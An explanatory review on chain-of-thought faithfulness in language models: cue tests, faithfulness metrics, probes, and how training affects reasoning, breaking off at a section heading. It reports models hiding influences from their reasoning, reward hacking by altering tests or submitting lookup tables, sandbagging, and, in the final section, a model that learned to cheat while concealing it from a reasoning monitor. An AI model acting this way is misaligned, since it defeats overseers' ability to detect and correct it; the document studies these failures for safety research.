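# Training language models to reason faithfully, and whether self-play debate helps

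## What faithful reasoning is and why training may not produce it

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a language model writes before its final answer. Researchers introduced it in 2022 as a prompting technique for hard problems. A model performs a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so writing out intermediate steps lets it compute more. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, even without a special prompt. The leading models now work this way.

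People also read a model's chain of thought to find out why the model answered as it did, and developers use other models to check the text for misbehaviour. Both uses assume some connection between the written reasoning and what produced the answer. A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer.

The idea of faithfulness predates reasoning models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) discussed explanations of language-processing systems in general and defined faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They argued against treating it as a yes-or-no property, because an explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses information, which means a determined critic will always find some input where the two differ. They called a strictly faithful interpretation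 a "unicorn" and asked instead whether an explanation is faithful enough to rely on for a given task or kind of input.

### An answer borrowed from the user

A model might answer C to a multiple-choice physics question, then answer B when the user adds "I think it's B" to the same question. In the second case, its chain of thought gives a clean derivation of B and never mentions the user's remark. That reasoning is unfaithful because it omits something that changed the answer.

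A faithful version might read: "The user favours B, I am not certain, I will go with B." This is poor physics reasoning, but faithfulness concerns only whether the text matches what drove the answer. Hase and Potts (2026) stress this about their own training method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. A model trained this way may defer to users as much as before, but its reasoning should be more likely to admit it. A model is also unfaithful if it attributes its answer to the user's remark when the remark made no difference.

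Faithfulness is separate from correctness. The chain of thought is just as unfaithful even if B is the right answer and every line of the derivation is valid. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue against using answer keys in any test of faithfulness, because a key reflects people's ideas of what the model should have done.

The textbook derivation also scores well on plausibility, meaning how convincing it looks to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to be possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. Asking people to rate explanations measures plausibility, not faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would not have needed the explanation. An unfaithful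 explanation can even improve users' decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes that developers report it on a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), separate from correctness and faithfulness. The derivation of B would score a 4.

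Finally, *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions accurately. The monitor is the model or person reading the output, so monitorability depends on the monitor as well as on the model being monitored. The paper gives the example of a model whose output is faithful but in French, which makes it unmonitorable to a monitor that knows no French. In the physics case, the property of interest is whether the user's opinion changed the answer, and a monitor that reads only the derivation has no evidence of this. A monitor that also sees the prompt and the answer might guess correctly simply because the answer matches what the user said. That would count as successful monitoring, even though the monitor learned nothing from the reasoning.

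The borrowed answer is a case of post-hoc rationalization, where the model writes a justification for a conclusion it has already reached. Davies and Bearman list two other ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The model may need the extra computation that writing makes possible, even though the words do not describe that computation. Or it may hide content in word choice or word order, which is called steganography. A training method that fixes post-hoc rationalization may not fix the other two.

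### The 2023 demonstration and its successors

Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put biasing material into prompts and looked at what models then wrote. In one case the prompt suggested an answer, as in the physics question. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) later reused this bias under the name "Suggested Answer". Hase and Potts describe the result as models interpreting the evidence selectively to reach seemingly predetermined conclusions. This is worse than simply omitting the bias from the reasoning, because the bias shaped which considerations the model brought up and how it weighed them. Someone reading the reasoning line by line would see an ordinary argument, and could detect the influence only by running the same question with and without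 the bias and comparing the answers.

Researchers now call such added material a cue or hint, and a common one says that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. Cues still change the answers of recent models. Hase and Potts tested twelve cues on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, using two-option questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Six of the cues flipped the model's answer 35% of the time on average, and the other six 16% of the time.

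Models differ widely in how often their reasoning acknowledges what influenced their answers. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) took only the science questions on which a hint had changed the answer, and had four frontier models judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Both models reason at length before answering, so learning to do that does not by itself determine how often a model's reasoning acknowledges such influences.

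### What the training signals reward

Supervised fine-tuning is one of the two main ways developers change what a model writes. They collect example texts and adjust the model so that it gives each successive word of those texts a higher probability. If the examples are explanations by people, the model learns to explain as people do. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss nearly this case, a text generator that has learned from human explanations, and conclude that plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. Choosing better human explanations would not solve this, because nobody knows the model's true reasons and so nobody can write them out by hand. Faithful examples have to come from another source, such as experiments on the model's behaviour.

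In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well. Reasoning models are usually trained with an outcome reward, which depends only on the final output, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of attempts at the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and usually divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This value, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of the whole attempt, including its reasoning.

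In the physics example, suppose B is correct and the model makes eight attempts with the user's remark in the prompt. Six end in B and two in C. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each attempt ending in B has an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.43, or about 0.58, and each attempt ending in C has an advantage of about −1.73. Of the six attempts ending in B, two attribute the answer to the user's opinion and four give the textbook derivation. All six have the same advantage because the reward depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on the reasoning.

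Rewarding all six attempts equally still changes the mix of styles. With four derivations and two admissions, training reinforces derivation twice as often, and in a simplified picture where the two styles compete, the more common one becomes more common. Outcome rewards therefore tend to entrench whatever habit of disclosure the model started with. If the correct answer is C instead, all six attempts score equally badly. The model may then learn to defer less, which is welcome, but it doesn't learn to admit deference when it still defers.

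Some tasks also reward the shortcut. Jia and colleagues built an arithmetic task in which a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and the prompt contains a professor's guess that is right three times out of four. A model that cannot do the sum can get three quarters of the available reward by copying the guess. In a second task, the model receives faulty code and some visible tests, and is rewarded for passing those tests. It can pass by submitting a lookup table of the expected outputs while its chain of thought describes an honest search for the bug. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Jia and colleagues observe that standard reinforcement learning can raise the reward while the model's reasoning mostly leaves out the shortcut.

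There is still a case for outcome rewards. When a problem is hard enough that the model needs its written steps, bad steps lead to bad answers, so the reward acts indirectly on the text. Guan and colleagues add that if nothing in training applies pressure to the style or content of the reasoning, the model has no incentive to keep relevant information out of it. They tracked two of OpenAI's large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Average monitorability rose early in both and then mostly held steady, apart from a notable dip midway through the second. It largely followed the length of the reasoning. Two runs are limited evidence, and Guan and colleagues name forces that could lower monitorability, including length penalties, which give a model reason to drop whatever it does not need for the answer. The runs suggest that outcome rewards need not make the reasoning less useful as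 evidence, but they do not show that such rewards make it faithful.

The natural remedy is a CoT reward, which scores the text of the reasoning. The danger is that a model can satisfy this reward by continuing a behaviour but no longer mentioning it.

### Which property to aim for

Before choosing a signal, a developer has to decide what it should produce, and researchers disagree about that.

Jia and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is useful for monitoring only when it faithfully reflects the computation behind the answer. In their account, information travels from the prompt to the answer both through the written reasoning and around it, and they want training to block the second route. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) set a similarly demanding standard in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They call a reasoning step faithful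 only if the model's internal activations encode the step's content and that encoding helps cause the output.

Guan and colleagues think this standard is stricter than safety work needs. A chain of thought never contains the model's full computation, but neither does a record of its actions or a reading of its activations at one layer, and all of these can still be useful to an overseer. For most practical purposes, then, it is enough to know, without establishing faithfulness, whether a monitor can reliably detect the properties that matter, such as whether the model is about to do harm. This is also easier to evaluate, because an experimenter can often find out independently whether a model cheated on a test and score the monitor against that fact, whereas no one can look up the model's true reasons. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points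 out, studies of faithfulness have to rely on proxies, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

Monitorability is always relative to a particular property and a particular monitor, so a better monitor raises the score even if the model doesn't change. Li and colleagues argue that evidence of monitorability doesn't establish faithfulness, or the reverse, and they offer a case in each direction. In the first, three language models acted as a jury on analyses of security flaws in code. They saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On the analyses by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the jury's verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, when always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. The jury unanimously accepted a technically incorrect claim that embedded null characters caused a buffer overflow. Yet suppressing a direction in the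 model's activations associated with identifying a vulnerability changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence that the stated step mattered, but the margin is thin, and Li and colleagues do not present it as proof of faithfulness.

Their second case resembles the physics question. A monitor correctly identified which answers an authority's hint had changed, while seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour. But a rule based only on the final answer did just as well as the monitor. The experiments are small, but the argument does not really depend on them, since the example of the model that reasons in French supports half of it without any data. A rise in a monitor's score after training is therefore good news about oversight, but it leaves open whether the reasoning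 has become more faithful.

Even people who want faithfulness disagree about what the text should contain in a harder case, where the model has settled on B before writing any reasoning and the text plays no causal part in the answer. One view is that the text should be empty, since readers assume a chain of thought shows how the model reached its answer. Another is that the model should answer first and explain afterwards. This at least makes no false claim about the order of events, though people's own after-the-fact explanations give little reason for confidence in the model's. A third view is that models should do all their thinking in writing, but this can only be an aspiration because a model must already compute a good deal just to read the prompt.

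Whether reasoning text that has no effect on the answer counts as faithful depends on the definition. Suppose the text reads "I chose B because the user did", and this is true. Hase and Potts count reasoning as faithful when it lets an observer predict the model's answer to a changed question, such as the same question without the user's remark. The sentence meets that definition. It fails the one used by Jia and colleagues, who also require that altering the reasoning would alter the answer. One research programme therefore trains models to give true reports and another trains them to depend on what they write, and success at the first does not guarantee success at the second.

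Idle reasoning may also become more common. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report that better base models and some architecture changes improve what a model can do without a chain of thought. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's September 2026 disclosure that GPT-6 Astra already shows a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with the company's earlier models.

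An outcome reward gives the derivation and the admission the same score, so training needs some other way to encourage the admission. Which training signals make a model's reasoning more faithful, rather than just more convincing or easier to monitor? And does it help to give the model an opponent, a second copy rewarded for exposing what the first left out?

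## Measuring faithfulness before and after training

To tell whether training has made a model's reasoning more faithful, a developer has to measure faithfulness before and after. Every test is indirect, because nobody can observe the model's true reasons directly. Some tests change the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions the change. Others damage the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, or look for the answer in the model's activations. The same chain of thought can pass one test and fail another.

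### Cue tests

The physics question with the user's opinion added is a small cue test. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large one on twelve open-weight reasoning models, with 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a cue, then again with a cue pointing to a wrong option. Young counted the cue as influential only if the answer changed and the new answer was the one the cue named. For those cases alone, a judge decided whether the chain of thought acknowledged the cue:

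verbalization rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue ÷ all influenced answers

Five of the cues were added text: a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had picked the suggested option in an earlier conversation, an answer key in the question's metadata, the answer an automated grader expected, and an answer taken from a database without authorization. Together they influenced 10,276 answers. The reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these answers with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, and in 82.6% according to a second classifier that combined keyword rules with a panel of three language models.

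| Model | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
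| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

The number of active parameters accounts for only about 7% of this variation between models. The type of cue matters nearly as much as the model. With Sonnet as the judge, models acknowledged the stolen answer 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. A model's overall rate therefore depends on the mix of cues used to measure it.

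Measured faithfulness also depends on the classifier. Chen and colleagues reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, while Young reported 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and different criteria for acknowledgement. To isolate the effect of the criteria, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared classifiers on the same 10,276 answers. The classifiers disagreed most when the cue was the professor's opinion, where the keywords and panel found acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. In 883 of these 2,034 cases, only the keywords and panel found acknowledgement, and in two only Sonnet did.

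A keyword match shows that the reasoning mentions the professor, whereas Sonnet had to judge whether the reasoning relied on the professor. Text such as "The professor says B, but let me work it out", followed by a derivation of B, can pass the first test and fail the second. Training could easily teach a model to write more sentences like that. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models under one classifier and seventh under the other, so a comparison before and after training means little unless the classifier stays the same.

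The result also depends on whether the classifier reads the reasoning trace or the final answer. A rougher keyword count found the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Cue tests also assume that the cue caused the change in the answer, but a model that samples its answers may switch by chance. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI handles this. OpenAI runs each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, and estimates the intervention's effect as p₁ − p₀, the difference in how often the target behaviour occurs. When the true effect is zero, about half of these estimates are still positive. If the test keeps all of those, it penalizes the reasoning for not mentioning an influence that did not exist. To avoid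 this, OpenAI uses 60% of the runs to decide whether a question shows a real effect and the other 40% to compute the score.

The correction overturned one of their own results. On a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), monitorability had seemed to fall late in a training run. Most of the apparent fall came from questions on which the model was not really sandbagging. After the correction, too few valid questions remained to report a score for that stage.

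Even a clean cue test covers only the influences an experimenter thought to plant. Young's rate also excludes answers the cue did not change, so a model that attributed every answer to the professor would score 100%.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Counterfactual simulatability tests both kinds of error. In the version used by Hase and Potts, a second model, the simulator, receives a question x, the first model's reasoning r and answer y, and a changed question x′. It then predicts the first model's answer to x′. If g is the simulator and y′ the answer the first model actually gave, the score is

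F = 1 if g(x, r, y, x′) = y′, and 0 otherwise.

A capable simulator will often be right without the reasoning, so Hase and Potts also run it without the reasoning and subtract that score from the score with it. A difference of +1 means the reasoning turned a wrong prediction into a right one, and −1 means the reverse.

The changed question can be the original without its cue, in which case the simulator's task amounts to predicting whether the cue changed the answer. Hase and Potts also had a language model write more varied changes, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely, or about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture. They kept only the changed questions where the simulator's own answer differed from the first model's, so that the simulator could not succeed just by solving the question itself.

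This measure covers more than planted cues, but the score still depends on the simulator and on which changes are tested. Unfaithful reasoning may also help the simulator by stating facts that predict the model's answers well, even though the model never used them.

Accuracy can also be misleading in tests with cues, because most cues leave most answers unchanged. Suppose a cue flips 40 of 200 answers, and a monitor that reads the reasoning correctly flags 10 of those 40 and wrongly flags 8 of the other 160. It is right about 10 + 152 = 162 answers, an accuracy of 81%, even though it missed three quarters of the flipped answers. A monitor that never flagged anything would score 80%.

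Hase and Potts therefore use the G-mean, which combines recall, the share of flipped answers the monitor catches, with specificity, the share of unflipped answers it correctly leaves alone:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Here recall is 10/40 = 25% and specificity is 152/160 = 95%, so the G-mean is √(0.25 × 0.95), about 0.49. The silent monitor and a monitor that always raises an alarm both score 0.

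If the monitor catches 30 of the 40 flipped answers after training and raises 24 false alarms, accuracy barely moves, to 83%, while the G-mean rises to about 0.80. That is an improvement, but 24 of the 54 alarms are now false. If the cue had flipped only 20 answers, the same recall and specificity would give the same G-mean, but 27 of 42 alarms would be false. The G-mean does not depend on how common the flips are, so it is useful for comparing cues of different strength, but a reader cannot judge from it alone how far to trust an admission.

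### Damaging the reasoning

Cue tests measure what a model discloses in its reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead tested whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning at all. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight multiple-choice tasks.

In their early-answering test, they cut a chain of thought after each sentence, made the model answer from what remained, and recorded how often it gave the same answer as with the full text. Plotted against the share of the reasoning kept, these results form a curve. The score is the area over the curve (AOC):

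AOC = 1 − area under the curve

For example, a model might write four-sentence chains of thought. When it answers with none of those sentences, its answer matches its final one 40% of the time. With the first one, two, three and four sentences, the match rate is 40%, 60%, 90% and 100%. If the chain's length is scaled to 1, the area under the curve is 0.65 and the area over the curve (AOC) is 0.35. A model whose answer never changes has an AOC of 0, which suggests that its answer was already determined before it wrote any reasoning.

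Their other test of this kind inserts a mistake into one sentence, lets the model continue from there, and records whether the final answer changes. The tasks ranked in almost the same order on both tests. Algebra word problems had the highest AOC, at 0.44 for early answering and 0.52 for mistakes. The easier of two sets of school science questions had the lowest, at 0.02 and 0.07. The model got 96% of those questions right with or without a chain of thought, so it had little need to use one.

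The score therefore depends heavily on how hard the task is for the model. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models reason less faithfully on most of these tasks. This makes it harder for a developer to compare a model before and after training. Training that made the model worse at answering directly could raise its AOC, and training that taught it more facts could lower it, without changing how accurately its stated reasons reflect its actual ones.

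Two more of their tests address the other ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. To see whether models merely benefit from the extra computation, they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, and accuracy did not improve. To check for information hidden in word choice, they had another model paraphrase the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same. Both results are evidence against these problems in that model, whose chains of thought averaged four sentences. They are weaker evidence about current reasoning models, whose median reasoning length in Young's study ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens (words or pieces of words).

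Later work often uses dots to test how much a model depends on its chain of thought. *CASE* (2026) replaces the whole chain with dots and defines the filler-token score as the share of answers that change. A higher score means that the model relies more on its reasoning.

Tests that damage a model's reasoning can give conflicting evidence about whether that reasoning matters. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studied five small models on four yes-or-no tasks, one of which was to spot anachronisms in statements about history. On that task, replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of any model's answers, but replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers. The models did not need their own reasoning, yet they followed bad reasoning when given it.

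A model can also fail these tests for good reasons. Its score falls if it notices an inserted mistake and still gives the right answer. Its score also falls if it truthfully admits deferring to the user but would give the same answer without the admission. But a persuasive derivation that never mentions the user scores well if it steers the model towards the user's answer.

### Can reasoning be faithful without mentioning the hint?

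Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have read too much into cue tests. Any explanation in words leaves things out, they say, so a chain of thought that omits the hint may only be incomplete, which is a lesser fault than misrepresenting how the model reached its answer.

They first confirmed the usual result in three small models. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not acknowledge the hint. They then ran other tests on those chains of thought. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. A second test trains the model to forget a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains of thought eligible for this test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

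Their most informative evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates two routes by which a hint can change an answer. Let p(prompt, reasoning) be the probability the model gives to the hinted option. Then, averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(hinted prompt, original reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original prompt, hinted reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

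where "hinted reasoning" is what the model wrote after seeing the hint, without mentioning it. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three datasets. The reasoning carried some of the hint's influence even though it never named the hint. How much it carried varied. An answer key in the metadata mostly acted directly, while black squares marking the suggested option mostly acted through the reasoning.

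Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the same question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains of thought mentions the hint, which they call faithful@k. If c of n samples mention it,

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. For one model with the professor hint, this came close to 0.9 at k = 16. They take the rise as a sign that the model was reasoning about the hint all along and merely left it out of most samples. But the formula can only rise as k grows. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its samples would reach about 0.89 at k = 16. They point out that the curve stayed nearly flat for the other two hints, but it would also do so if the chance of a mention were close to zero. A monitor, in any case, usually reads one chain of thought and not the best of sixteen.

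The language model that judged whether a chain of thought acknowledged the hint is another weakness, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and forgetting tests on chains of thought that contained no wording from the hint, and the conclusions held.

The mediation result shows convincingly that unacknowledged hints do not always bypass the text. But it does not make those chains of thought more useful to someone who wants to know whether the professor's opinion changed the answer. Turpin and colleagues warned in 2023 about derivations like these, which favour the professor's option without acknowledging its influence. Cue tests measure whether a model discloses a hint's influence, while the tests that Zaman and Srivastava prefer measure whether the answer depends on the chain of thought. Zaman and Srivastava are right to warn, though, that a model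 rewarded for naming planted hints may learn to do only that.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues wanted measures that need no planted cue. Writing P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they ask for three properties:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning determines the answer, so the uncertainty left once C is known, the entropy H(A | C), is low.
- Completeness: the prompt adds almost nothing once C is known, so the conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
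- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so changing the reasoning changes the answer.

They estimate sufficiency with a separate model q, as H_q(A | C), which shows how much the text would tell an outside reader. For the other two properties they hide part of the input while the model answers, and measure how far the probabilities of the answers move. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

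KL-DE = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) ), with the prompt hidden

KL-Nec = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) ), with the reasoning hidden

A low KL-DE should indicate completeness, and a high KL-Nec should indicate necessity. A second pair of measures uses gradients. For each token t, let g_t be the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to that token's embedding, which shows how sensitive the answer is to small changes there. Then

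Grad-DE = sum of g_t over the prompt ÷ sum of g_t over all tokens

Grad-Nec = sum of g_t over the reasoning ÷ sum of g_t over all tokens

and faithful reasoning should have a low Grad-DE and a high Grad-Nec.

Jia and colleagues checked whether these measures could rank the two models from their hint experiment on GPQA, Qwen3-8B (89.4% acknowledged) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B (54.3%). The entropy and gradient measures ranked them in the expected order. KL-Nec reversed the order, by a statistically significant margin. This may be because a model that openly follows a hint in the prompt hardly relies on its reasoning, so hiding the reasoning changes little.

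KL-DE has a different fault. When a model is almost certain of its answer, small differences in that certainty change the measure a lot. Reinforcement learning often makes models more certain, so a change in KL-DE during training may have nothing to do with faithfulness. For these reasons, Jia and colleagues rely mainly on the gradient measures, and they describe all of them as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

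The check is weak because it compares only two models, so a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have a 50% chance of ranking them correctly. It also uses verbalization as the standard for faithfulness, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

A more basic gap in the definitions is that they miss influence that shaped the chain of thought but went unmentioned. They can detect only influence that reaches the answer without going through the text. I(P; A | C) can never exceed H(A | C). A chain of thought that ends "so the answer is B" leaves almost no uncertainty about the answer, so it also counts as nearly complete, whatever it left out. The textbook derivation in the physics example would pass both tests.

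When the reasoning does mention a hint, a further test by Jia and colleagues shows whether the mention matters. They change the hint's value either in the prompt or in the chain of thought and compare how far each change moves the answer:

(KL from changing the reasoning − KL from changing the prompt) ÷ (sum of the two)

The result lies between −1 and 1. A positive value means the answer follows the hint as written in the reasoning, and a negative value means it follows the prompt.

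### Reading an answer before the reasoning

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some fact from a model's internal activations. If a probe can predict the answer before the model has written any reasoning, the reasoning may be a justification for a choice already made.

Cox and colleagues placed their probe at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Let's think step by step". They scored it by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is chance. On anachronisms and judgements about social behaviour, the AUC was above 0.98 for every model. On logical deduction, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Writing out the reasoning helped most on that task, raising one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%, so it makes sense that the answer was harder to predict beforehand.

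They then pushed the model's activations along the probe's direction while the model reasoned. This flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in random directions, which suggests that the probe's direction influences the answer. In one case, the model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In a reasoning model, however, pushes of either kind flipped few answers.

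Other work does find early decisions in reasoning models. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could detect whether a model would call an external tool, sometimes before its first reasoning token. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of these decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often rationalized the new choice in its reasoning.

How early a model commits to an answer depends on the question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b using a probe, early answering and a monitor that read only the text. On MMLU, the probe could predict the final answer long before the text indicated one. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, the probe and the monitor improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, but a gap remained for gpt-oss-120b. Scalena, Candussio and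 colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop writing, and that later steps don't change the answer's probability.

A successful probe does not always show that the model has settled on an answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) probed a model just before it named a wrong option that it would go on to reject. The probe identified the upcoming option 96.6% of the time, while a matching probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, near the 18.6% expected by chance. In this setting the activations mostly revealed the next word. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the upcoming option, so mistaking the next word for a decision is a risk to check for rather than a general rule. Cox and colleagues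 mostly avoid this risk by probing at a point where the model is not about to name an answer.

Another reason position matters is that activations at the end of the reasoning may simply contain what the model has just written. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe did no better than a text-only baseline for the first three quarters of the reasoning, then became almost perfect at the end.

Reasoning is unfaithful when a model has already settled on an answer but writes as if it were still weighing the options. An early answer alone does not make the reasoning unfaithful, because a model that writes "I know this one, it is B" has described the situation accurately.

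### Testing a trained model

These measures agree only weakly. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares its own measure with others, using one model, Llama3.1-8B, and one set of logic questions. The correlations ranged from about 0.10, for tests that alter the text, to 0.30, for a measure based on the model's internal circuits. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, and some reflects the difference between disclosing an influence and depending on the text, so a gain on one measure is weak evidence of a gain on another.

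Training makes this worse because it reinforces whatever raises the score. A developer should therefore judge a trained model by a measure from a different family than the one used in training. If training rewarded the model for admitting cues, the developer can change the cue inside the reasoning and see whether the answer changes to match. This helps distinguish an admission that affects the answer from a stock phrase. Early answering is a worse choice here because an honest admission can lower the score. If training aimed to make the answer depend on the reasoning, a cue test can show whether the reasoning also reveals what influenced the answer.

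The final test should use cues that did not appear in training, including some of a different kind. Hase and Potts kept six of their twelve cues for testing only. The improvement from their training did not extend to cues that argued against an option instead of for one, which a test that only reworded cues citing a professor would have missed.

The developer also needs to count false confessions, where the reasoning credits a cue that made no difference:

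false-confession rate = unaffected answers whose reasoning credits the cue ÷ all unaffected answers

If every false alarm in the earlier example came from a false confession, the false confession rate rose from 8 in 160 to 24 in 160, or from 5% to 15%, while the G-mean improved. In practice, some false alarms happen because the monitor misreads the reasoning, so someone has to check the reasoning itself. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the cue had no effect, because the cue may have made the model surer of an answer it already favoured. The safest cases to count are questions where repeated runs with and without the cue give the same mix of answers.

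## When rewarding the reasoning teaches a model to hide things

Any measure of faithfulness can be used as a reward, and so can any monitor that reads the reasoning. But if a monitor penalizes reasoning that mentions cheating, a model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not mentioning it. When cheating also raises the outcome reward, the model gets the most reward by cheating and leaving it out of its reasoning, which researchers call obfuscation.

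### A monitor inside the reward

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) documented the first clear case. Its first result was encouraging. GPT-4o, a weaker model, monitored one of OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models during training on coding tasks, where two exploits had spread to nearly every environment. GPT-4o caught 60% of the instances when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought.

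The researchers then added a monitor's verdict to the reward. A less advanced model had to repair small codebases until their tests passed, and the researchers deliberately left it an easy way to cheat by altering the tests, which its instructions forbade. They could detect this by restoring the original tests and rerunning them, without reading the model's reasoning.

When rewarded only for outcomes, the model cheated more and more and discussed it openly in its chain of thought. Halfway through training, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost every case. When the reward also required the model not to trigger that monitor, the model wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. The model now discussed plausible repairs in its reasoning, then altered the tests anyway.

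The penalty worked early in training, when the penalized model solved more problems honestly than the unpenalized one and cheated no more often. Baker and colleagues compared the two models by drawing up to 32 attempts at each problem and keeping the first one the monitor accepted. From about a quarter of the way through training, the penalized model's accepted attempts were increasingly cheats, while the unpenalized model's rarely were. By the midpoint, the unpenalized model often produced no acceptable attempt at all. A developer can tell from such failures that something has gone wrong, even though they look like the worse outcome, whereas the monitor always accepted one of the penalized model's attempts.

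Baker and colleagues could see the change only because they had an independent test for cheating. Without one, a developer would have seen better scores and cleaner reasoning, and would not have known when to stop.

The cheats in this experiment were simple, and a monitor that also read the model's edits would have caught them easily. More elaborate cheats may be harder to carry out without written reasoning. Baker and colleagues expected this protection to weaken as models learn to do more without a chain of thought.

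### A penalty that reached the reasoning by accident

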